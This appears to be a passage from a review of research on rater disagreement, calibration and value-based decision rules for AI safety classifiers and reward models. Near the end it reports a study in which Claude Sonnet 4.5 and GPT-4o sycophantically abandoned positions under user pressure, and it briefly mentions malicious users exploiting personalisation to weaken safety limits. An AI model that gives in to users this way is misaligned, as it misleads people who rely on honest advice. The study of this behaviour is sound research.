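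Two groups can have similar averages but disagree on many individual items. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) used EPIC, an irony dataset that records raters' gender. Men called 32.3% of items ironic and women 30.4%, but the majority of men and the majority of women gave opposite answers on 26% of items. That 26% doesn't by itself show that men and women judge irony differently, because chance could explain many of the disagreements if only a few men and women rated each item. For instance, if everyone had a 31% chance of calling any item ironic, the majorities of three men and three women would differ on 35% of items. The figure would be lower for real items, which vary in how ironic they seem.

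The researchers then compared each model's predictions with the men's and the women's label distributions. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Model | Men's labels | Women's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 |
| The same model, calibrated after training | 0.212 | 0.249 |
| Trained on label distributions | 0.205 | 0.244 |

Soft labels improved the model's scores for both men and women, although calibrating the model trained on majority labels achieved most of the same improvement. The gap between men and women hardly changed. Bisharat and colleagues explain that a shared model makes one prediction per item, so it can't match both groups where they differ. The gap doesn't prove that the model favours men, because the score also depends on how many raters of each gender an item has.

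### Calibrating to clusters of values

Group calibration requires a model that can give different groups different predictions. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) built one called MC-STL (MultiCalibrated Subjective Task Learner), which first sorts labels into clusters in one of three ways.

One way to group labels is by the similarity of their written rationales. For the duties in ValuePrism, this produced three clusters, centred on care, on protection and the law, and on dignity and autonomy. Another way is to use an existing list of values. GPT-4o assigned ValuePrism labels to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security and tradition, while the HH-RLHF preference data already had seven categories from earlier work. The last way is to group labels by the rater's sociocultural identity, such as age, gender and region.

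The model converts the text into a list of numbers, adds a learned embedding for each cluster the label belongs to, and predicts the label from the sum. For ordinary labels, training minimises

Σ CE(y, p) + λ₁ Σ_k α_k KL(P_k ‖ Q_k) + λ₂ Σ_k ‖e_k‖²

The first term is the usual classification loss on each rater's label y, given the predicted probability p. The second compares P_k, the observed label rate of cluster k, with a predicted rate, Q_k. The weight α_k is larger for clusters whose rate differs more from that of the whole dataset. The third term keeps the embeddings e_k small to limit overfitting. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. For preference data, Parappan and Henao drop the second term and let the model learn how much to scale down each cluster's score gaps.

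Rate matching encourages group calibration but doesn't guarantee it, because Q_k is approximately the share of predictions that exceed the cluster's observed rate, not the average predicted probability. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of labels from holders of B on prompts 1 and 2, and its observed rate is 62%. If a model correctly predicts 90% and 34% for the two prompts, half of its predictions exceed 62%. Q_k is then 50% rather than 62%, so the model incurs a small loss even though its predictions are correct.

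The table compares MC-STL with two models that have no cluster information, one trained on every label and one only on majority labels. The calibration slope is the slope of a line fitted to observed frequencies against predicted probabilities within each cluster, and is ideally 1. It is a more direct test than the slope in Parappan and Henao's earlier work. The minority score uses only labels that other raters outvoted. With two possible labels, it is the average probability that the model gave to the outvoted label. DICES has three possible labels, so the score there also includes partial credit for near misses.

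| Clusters | Dataset | Slope: MC-STL | Slope: every label | Minority score: MC-STL | Minority score: every label | Minority score: majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationales | ValuePrism duties | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Schwartz's values | ValuePrism | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Seven value categories | HH-RLHF | 1.02 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Sociocultural identity | DICES | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
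| Sociocultural identity | D3 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

MC-STL's slopes are close to 1 for every type of cluster. It also distinguishes labels better than the model trained on every label, by 0.02 to 0.07 in AUROC (or accuracy, for HH-RLHF). On HH-RLHF, the average slope of 0.94 for the model trained on every label is misleading because its slopes vary widely between clusters, with a standard deviation of 0.55, compared with 0.05 for MC-STL.

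The rationale result is the least applicable to new users. The program chooses a cluster for each test label by reading the rationale given for that label, so the model has information about the reason for the judgment it must predict. Someone who has just sent a prompt to a chatbot hasn't written a rationale. The minority score on HH-RLHF is also weak evidence, since only 74 items had conflicting labels.

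On D3, MC-STL was better calibrated to the groups but worse at predicting outvoted labels. As training improved calibration, the minority score gradually fell. The dataset records only gender, age and region. Parappan and Henao explain that a category such as "Asian" can combine contrasting cultures, and that matching its average erases the differences within it. A model can therefore look fair to every recorded group and still lose the minority views inside those groups, as one would expect from the ecological fallacy.

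Value categories can misdescribe people too. Psychologists approved 93% of the assignments to Schwartz's ten values that they checked, but approving a suggested value is easier than choosing the same one independently. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), people read 1,000 short Russian texts and chose the most prominent of those ten values in each. Two people agreed only 62.4% of the time. MC-STL reduces this problem by letting a label belong to several values.

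### Raters who often disagree with others

Some dissenters belong to no recorded group. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets to find out whether models predict these dissenters less well. The algorithms ranged from simple averages to language models with a separate output for each rater. All relied on raters' past behaviour, not on demographics or declared values.

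For each rater, the researchers calculated how often other people gave the same text a different rating. They related this disagreement to the algorithms' squared error on that rater, divided by the square of the rating range. This scaled error rose by 0.025 for each standard deviation of disagreement (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale spanning 100 points, that adds 250 to the mean squared error, so a typical error of 20 points would grow to about 25.

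The share of the dataset a rater had labelled had no significant effect (estimate 0.001, confidence interval −0.001 to 0.003). Collecting more labels from dissenters may therefore not be enough to fix the problem, although the study compared existing raters and didn't test what happens when the same person labels more.

The result held when Lowmanstone and colleagues left out any one family of algorithms, so it doesn't depend only on simple averages that ignore who the rater is. But it doesn't prove that the algorithms are biased against minority values. Raters who click at random also disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict them. Distinguishing these raters from those who hold minority values would require repeated labels from the same people.

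Modelling raters individually can recover some of their differences. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) used 35,108 tweets in which 23 trained raters had marked five moral concerns. They compared ordinary BERT with a version that has a separate layer for each rater. The table shows F1 scores out of 100 for predicting individual raters' labels.

| Moral concern | Ordinary BERT | With rater layers | Gain |
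|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | 72.9 | 16.6 |
| Authority | 57.3 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | 70.0 | 7.9 |
| Care | 67.4 | 75.1 | 7.7 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | 74.9 | 5.2 |

The gains were largest for purity and authority and smallest for fairness. Ren and colleagues connect this to earlier research in which nearly everyone endorsed care and fairness as moral concerns, while fewer people endorsed the other three. A shared model may therefore lose the most information where moral outlooks differ most. But the raters were judging which concerns a tweet expressed, and may not have shared those concerns themselves.

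Some of the gain also comes from labelling habits, since a simpler version that adjusts only for each rater's tendency to use each label achieved about 40% of the average improvement. All the test raters had appeared in training, so the results don't extend to new people. When the researchers averaged the 23 layers' predictions to get one label per tweet, the model matched the combined human labels less well than ordinary BERT did, so a developer who needs a single label can't rely on modelling each rater separately and averaging.

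### What a written value leaves out

A declared value can protect a view that would lose a vote, but someone must first write that value down as a rule. A model can then apply the rule regardless of how many people support it.

Even public consultation leaves some views out. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which about 1,000 US adults proposed over 1,100 principles for Anthropic's models and cast over 38,000 votes. The resulting "public constitution" included statements that reached a threshold of consensus within the project's opinion groups, so a view held by only a few people in each group would not qualify. The paper also warns that such projects need better ways to distinguish bad-faith proposals from unpopular but legitimate views.

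Inferring principles from people's choices can exclude minorities in a similar way. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had language models propose principles that explain preference data. Their improved method discards principles that match too few of the choices. Suppose 30% of raters prefer responses that defer to religious authority and everyone else prefers the opposite. The principle "prefer deference to religious authority" would match only 30% of the choices, so the method would discard it even though it describes the minority perfectly. A developer could keep it by inferring principles separately for each rater or cluster of raters.

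Other values are hard to put into words. With the original method, a language model given up to 30 inferred principles predicted 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Unstated values don't explain all of the remaining 35.5%, since raters are inconsistent and the inferred principles may be poor. The list also doesn't specify how to combine its principles. When Clifford and colleagues applied each principle separately and combined the results by vote, the outcome matched the language model's overall judgment only 73% of the time. Someone who values both honesty and kindness may know which matters more in a particular conversation without being able to state a general rule.

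Examples can convey some of what a rule leaves out. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) recommends supplementing vague principles with human decisions on concrete cases, much as courts clarify laws. It also recommends drawing these cases from diverse contexts and cultural backgrounds. If all the decisions came from people with the majority's outlook, the model would learn the majority's reading of the principle.

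People who state the same value can also disagree about what it requires. To test how much the wording leaves open to interpretation, He and colleagues asked five language models whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the cases. For a rule about recognising universal equality and fair treatment, this happened in over 85% of cases. Models are not a substitute for people, but the human raters in Röttger and colleagues' study also disagreed often when given a short definition.

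Telling all five models to use the same interpretive approach, such as a narrow or a broad reading, generally reduced their disagreement. Someone still has to choose the approach, and the models then don't reflect the views of people who accept the rule but read it differently. If nobody chooses, the reading depends on each model's built-in leanings. Most of the models tended towards broad readings, but they favoured narrow ones for some rules, including one against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

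Training on the individual votes of people who state a value would preserve these differences. For holders of B on prompt 1, the model would learn to predict a 90% chance of "unsafe" instead of only the label "unsafe". To predict which three of the 30 will say "safe", it would need a more detailed description of their values or some of their past labels.

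## Turning a prediction into a decision

Even a perfect prediction of how raters will label a prompt doesn't determine what to do with it. On prompt 1 from the opening example, 34% of all raters say "unsafe", including 10% of the 70 who hold value A and 90% of the 30 who hold value B. A safety classifier that predicts all three figures correctly still has to block the prompt or allow it. The label distribution doesn't determine how many "unsafe" labels are enough to block it. Conditioning on a declared value nearly determines the label, but somebody still has to choose between A and B.

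### Several rules for one prompt

The usual rule is a majority vote. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, keeps a type of harm if at least half of the raters selected it and describes this threshold as common practice.

A 50% threshold treats it as equally bad to overrule someone who says "unsafe" and someone who says "safe". Suppose a developer thinks that overruling an "unsafe" is k times as bad. If a share p of raters says "unsafe", blocking is the better choice when

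kp > 1 − p, which means p > 1/(1 + k)

With k = 1, the threshold is 50% and the classifier allows prompt 1. With k = 2, the threshold is one third and the classifier blocks it, although the prediction hasn't changed.

A developer can also change whose judgments count by choosing a jury or a declared value. The table shows the result of each rule for prompt 1 and for prompt 2, where 34% of each group says "unsafe". The rules based on a jury or a declared value use a simple majority.

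| Rule | "Unsafe" on prompt 1 | Decision | "Unsafe" on prompt 2 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all raters | 34% | allow | 34% | allow |
| Threshold of one third | 34% | block | 34% | block |
| Jury of 8 holders of A and 4 of B | 37% | allow | 34% | allow |
| Jury of 5 holders of A and 7 of B | 57% | block | 34% | allow |
| Value A | 10% | allow | 34% | allow |
| Value B | 90% | block | 34% | allow |

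The stricter threshold also blocks prompt 2, although the disagreement there has nothing to do with values. A jury with more people who hold B blocks only the prompt they object to. No rule satisfies everyone, since allowing prompt 1 overrules 34 people and blocking it overrules 66.

### Choosing a jury

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced the jury rule in *Jury Learning*. They argue that if a developer knows only that 40% of raters would call a comment toxic, the developer can't act on that figure without also knowing who those raters are and why they disagree. In their system, the developer fills a jury, typically with 12 seats, by choosing particular raters or kinds of rater, such as six women and six men.

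A model then predicts how each rater in the dataset would score the comment. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each jury, and takes the median of these averages as the verdict. It also reports how often a jury with the same composition would have decided differently.

That last figure can matter a lot. If a program drew juries of six holders of A and six of B from the 100 raters, about 42% of the juries would tie on prompt 1 and the rest would divide almost evenly. The tie-breaking rule would often determine the outcome. With seven holders of B and five of A, about 63% of juries would vote to block and 29% would tie.

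The system can also search for the smallest change in the jury that reverses a verdict. On prompt 1, a jury of eight people who hold A and four who hold B allows the prompt, and three seats would have to switch from A to B before an average jury blocked it. If a platform removed someone's post, that person could use this search to see how much the decision depended on who was on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues trained the system on the toxicity ratings that Fleisig and colleagues later used. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error in predicting one rater's score was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that had no information about the rater. A version given only the raters' groups had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from modelling individuals. The system's juries can include only people who have already labelled texts, so they come from a fixed panel.

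To see what juries people would choose, the researchers recruited 18 content moderators, mostly from Discord and Reddit, and analysed 16 of their juries. Compared with the raters behind the original labels, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. On average, the juries reversed an ordinary classifier's verdict on 13.6% of comments. Two random raters disagreed on those comments 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the rest.

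The new juries don't account for all of these reversals, because the model changed too. When both models predicted the average score of the same ten raters, the jury model's error was 0.27 and the ordinary classifier's was 0.41. Running the jury model with the dataset's original mix of raters would have isolated the effect of the moderators' choices.

A developer can also choose jurors who will give the verdict the developer wants. Gordon and colleagues accept that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and they recommend publishing each jury's composition and letting the public try other compositions. They also warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid taking a position on its own rules or accepting blame for its decisions.

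### Combining weights and values

All the rules in the table except the stricter threshold come from the earlier sum over values, with adjustable weights w(v) in place of the population shares P(v):

share saying "unsafe" = Σ_v w(v) P("unsafe"|x,v)

The majority rule uses the population shares as weights, while a jury uses the developer's choice of seats. Conditioning on a declared value gives that value a weight of 1 and all others 0. On prompt 1, the predicted share for blocking is 10% + 80% × w(B), so blocking gets a majority only if B has more than half of the weight.

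To use the formula, a developer needs labels from enough people known to hold each value. If 30 holders of B rate an item and 90% call it unsafe, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. With three holders of B, it would be 17 points. Wu and Bodhwani describe the resulting trade-off, in which narrower groups hide fewer differences but leave fewer people for estimating each group's answer.

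Predicting a population's answer also requires an estimate of how common each value is, and a convenient pool of paid raters may not reflect the public. Xu and colleagues recommend defining the target population, recruiting by quota and reweighting the answers, as opinion surveys do. Such corrections require information about the raters, but Xu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that major model developers almost stopped reporting raters' backgrounds after 2022. Muhumuza and colleagues couldn't test a jury rule on HateXplain because they lacked this kind of information.

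Errors in the weights matter most near a threshold. With a threshold of one third, the decision on prompt 1 changes if the share of raters who hold B is below 29% instead of 30%. The share in a random sample of 100 people would typically be off by four or five points, so chance in recruitment could determine whether the classifier blocks the prompt.

A developer can also use the predictions for each value to decide how to handle an item before anyone chooses weights. On prompt 1, the answers under A and B differ by 80 percentage points, so the developer has to decide whose view to follow. On prompt 2 they don't differ, so it makes more sense to rewrite the instructions or ask a person to review the prompt. If a platform adopts A as its written policy, it can also use the predictions to report that 27 of the 30 holders of B would object to allowing prompt 1.

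### Training on every rating

The best-known evidence that keeping disagreement improves safety comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,095 people in the US and Germany each rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, producing 27,375 ratings, 5,475 of them for toxicity. The prompts were about gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filtering. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in roughly 85% of cases.

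The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. They repeated the training with five ways of handling disagreement and had GPT-4o-mini score the toxicity of the resulting models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in toxicity score after fine-tuning.

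| Toxicity ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating (0.242 against 0.158). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains information that makes models safer.

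The second row makes this explanation doubtful. Like a majority vote, an average gives each response a single label and hides how the raters disagreed, yet it worked almost as well as using every rating. Majority voting may have done badly because it suits this scale poorly. Three raters with five options will often give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. The majority rating is then one rater's rating, which would explain why majority voting and using a single rater had similar results.

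The amount of training data differs as well. There were 5,475 individual ratings but only 1,761 responses, and the raters were unanimous on perhaps 260 of those responses. The weak result for unanimous responses may be due to the small dataset.

How the ratings were combined affected toxicity scores more than the raters' gender did. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. The gap between using every rating and using only the majority rating was 0.084, more than twice as large.

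The experiment also doesn't measure whether the models represent people who disagree. A chatbot can become less toxic by GPT-4o-mini's standard without reflecting any minority view. Two experts checked 50 responses and agreed with GPT-4o-mini's scores 85% of the time, but they and GPT-4o-mini used the same definition of toxicity. The result is useful to developers choosing labels for preference training, but it is only indirect evidence about reward models, and the study trained no safety classifier.

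### Predicting opinions on new questions

A developer who bases decisions on a predicted distribution needs predictions for questions that nobody has labelled. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested this with Llama-3.2 1B, a small language model, on 1,506 questions from US opinion surveys. Jo fine-tuned the model to match the percentage of people who chose each answer.

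| Model | Average Wasserstein distance from people's answers |
|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, on training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, on new questions | 0.13 |

The fine-tuned model did almost as well on new questions as on its training questions. It also came close to the method in the third row, which can't be used in practice because finding the best temperature for a question requires that question's true answers.

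Jo then trained on one topic at a time and tested on seven others. Nearly every combination improved on the original model. The largest gains were between related topics, such as from questions about politics or COVID-19 to questions about trust in institutions. Some of the improvement may have little to do with opinions. Using a single temperature for all questions, which only makes the model more or less confident, achieved about half of the main improvement, and the test across topics did not include this baseline.

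The surveys all describe the same country, so the study doesn't test whether the model could predict a population with different values.

Fine-tuning also worsened the model's general knowledge on most of the subjects shown. In a second experiment, Jo trained the same model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, where contestants guess what 100 people said. This time its general knowledge improved, but it often stopped before a joke's punchline and cut off about a third of its short stories. Jo suggests it had learned to end its answers early. A developer can avoid such damage to a chatbot by using a separate model to predict the distribution.

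### Reward models and the shared default

With a reward model, the decision depends partly on how hard the developer optimises. Let π₀ be the language model before training and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. The ideal result of training satisfies

π(a)/π(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

Suppose 34% of raters prefer response a, so the score gap is −0.66, and the original model gives both responses equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives response a 34% of the time, matching the raters. With β = 0.1, it gives response a about 0.1% of the time. Training on a perfectly calibrated reward model can therefore produce a chatbot that almost never gives the response a third of raters prefer.

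People who talk to a chatbot separately can get different answers. If they disagree about length or tone, each can state a preference, and the chatbot can follow it without affecting other users. The developer can put the preference in the reward model's input or train a separate language model on each member of a reward ensemble. A wrong guess about taste is also easy to correct, because the user can ask for a shorter answer, for example.

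Developers still need a shared default for users who haven't stated anything and for texts that many people read together. The developer then has to choose weights, but the response can acknowledge more than one view. Xu and colleagues cite work in which a language model helped small groups find common ground on political issues by combining their written opinions into a joint statement.

### Safety classifiers and irreversible harm

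A safety classifier often has to protect people who aren't in the conversation. Someone who asks for help finding a stranger's home address may sincerely hold a value that permits it, but the stranger has not agreed to that value. Following each user's declared value is therefore much harder to defend for safety than for writing style.

The two possible errors also have different consequences. A user whose harmless question is blocked can rephrase it or appeal, but nobody can take back working instructions for a weapon once the classifier has allowed them. Irreversible harm is therefore a reason to choose a large k. With k = 19, for example, the classifier blocks a prompt when more than 5% of raters object.

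However, a low threshold can't correct for what raters don't know. The share of raters who say "unsafe" measures opinion, not the probability of harm. If no rater recognises a dangerous chemical recipe, the share is 0% and the recipe is allowed at every threshold. Such cases need experts and a written rule.

Li and colleagues found that people rating 150 prompts gave higher harm ratings to those involving immediate dangers, such as self-harm or crime, than to those involving psychological or social harms. This could be a sensible judgment about severity, or raters could be overlooking harms that are slow or hard to picture. If they are overlooking them, a threshold based on their votes will give too little protection against those harms.

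### Limits on what users can change

*MOSAIC* (2026) notes that some systems, such as CoSA, let users set their own safety rules. But *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that malicious users could exploit personalisation to weaken safety limits.

One solution is to check fixed limits before applying the user's value:

1. If the item breaks a fixed limit, block it.
2. Otherwise, apply the user's declared value, or the default if there is none.

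The check in step 1 should not receive the user's declared value as input, so that a cleverly written value can't influence it. Users can then make the rules as strict as they like but relax them only within the limits. For example, a parent could choose B for a child's account, but no declared value would permit instructions for a weapon.

The limits need to be narrow to leave room for the user's choice. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) distinguishes restrictions that prevent serious harm, which can be compatible with respect for users, from defaults that are merely hard to turn off. Its example of the second is a chatbot that stays warm and empathetic with someone who prefers professional distance. Such a default can reduce the user's autonomy without protecting anyone.

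Fixed limits are value judgments too. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that describing them as safety measures makes this easy to forget. Few people object when a model refuses to explain how to build a bomb, but a model may help to optimise a factory farm even though many people think factory farming is unethical. Writing the limits down as a policy at least shows which value judgments the developer has made.

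Models can also have unwritten limits. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) reports that models are harder to steer towards values, such as self-enhancement, that conflict with their prosocial defaults. Someone who puts personal success first may therefore get a less faithful answer than someone who puts helping others first, even when neither request is dangerous. A developer could justify this difference on safety grounds only by treating ambition as a risk.

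### Arguments about whose view should govern

Xu and colleagues argue that preserving variation in labels is a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and not just a way to improve a model's performance. They reason that language models now influence people's decisions and political beliefs on a large scale, so erasing differences between people's judgments can affect society even if the model's accuracy is unchanged. They accept that some situations require one decision, and suggest following the example of courts, which issue a binding ruling but record the judges' dissent.

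For a safety classifier, that could mean blocking prompt 1 and recording that 66% of raters would have allowed it. This preserves the disagreement for later review, but the person who wrote the prompt still doesn't get an answer. The argument supports keeping individual labels more strongly than it supports any rule for acting on them. Some variation is also just error, which has no value of its own, and Xu and colleagues concede that it is hard to separate from real differences in judgment.

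Sorensen and colleagues argued for value profiles on the grounds that people endorse their values but don't choose their demographics, and the same argument supports declared values. A woman who disagrees with most women doesn't have to accept a prediction based on her gender if she can state her own view. People can also revise a declared value after seeing what follows from it.

But demographics can matter for reasons other than predicting opinions. Ten of the 16 moderators in Gordon and colleagues' study prioritised groups the sample comments targeted, and seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge. Someone who has often faced a particular kind of abuse may recognise a coded insult that others miss, whatever their values. People can also easily misreport their values. Someone who wants a permissive answer can claim to hold A, which is another reason not to let declared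 values override limits that protect others.

Written policies have the advantage that outsiders can read and challenge them. Ali and colleagues object that methods based on fixed principles bypass human disagreement, because a small group settles the principles in advance. This is a good objection to a policy that a company writes alone, but a label distribution also involves hidden choices, including which raters to recruit and where to set the threshold. Developers can publish those choices, as they can a policy or a jury's composition. Publishing a rule is useful only if the model follows it, and current models often misapply long or complicated policies.

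The most serious objection to following each user's values is that it can turn into flattery. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that a chatbot that adapts to each user may look pluralistic across all its users while never showing any of them a different view. Preference training makes this more likely if, as *Positive Alignment* suggests, users sometimes prefer flattery to the truth.

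Vishwarupe and colleagues tested two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, in conversations where a user asked for guidance and then insisted on a view without offering new evidence. In one example, the user wants to put an entire emergency fund into a single cryptocurrency and tells the model to just confirm the plan. Three people outside the research team coded the responses.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (198 conversations) | GPT-4o (100 conversations) |
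|---|---|---|
| Moved towards the user's view | 73% | 81% |
| Revisions based on a new reason or argument | 18% | 11% |
| Revisions that simply gave in | 49% | 62% |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of the revisions. Both models changed their position under pressure far more often than for a good reason. They resisted pressure best when the facts could be checked and worst on personal and professional questions. The researchers wrote the conversations to put the models under pressure, so the figures don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so moving towards those users was not necessarily a mistake.

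The study tested pressure to accept a conclusion, which is different from applying a declared value. In P(y|x,v), v is supposed to be a standard from which the label y follows. If v is "my plan is right", the input already contains the answer. A user who declares that financial security matters most has given a real standard, and the cryptocurrency plan fails it. A model that follows this value would have to label the plan bad, even if the user insists it is right.
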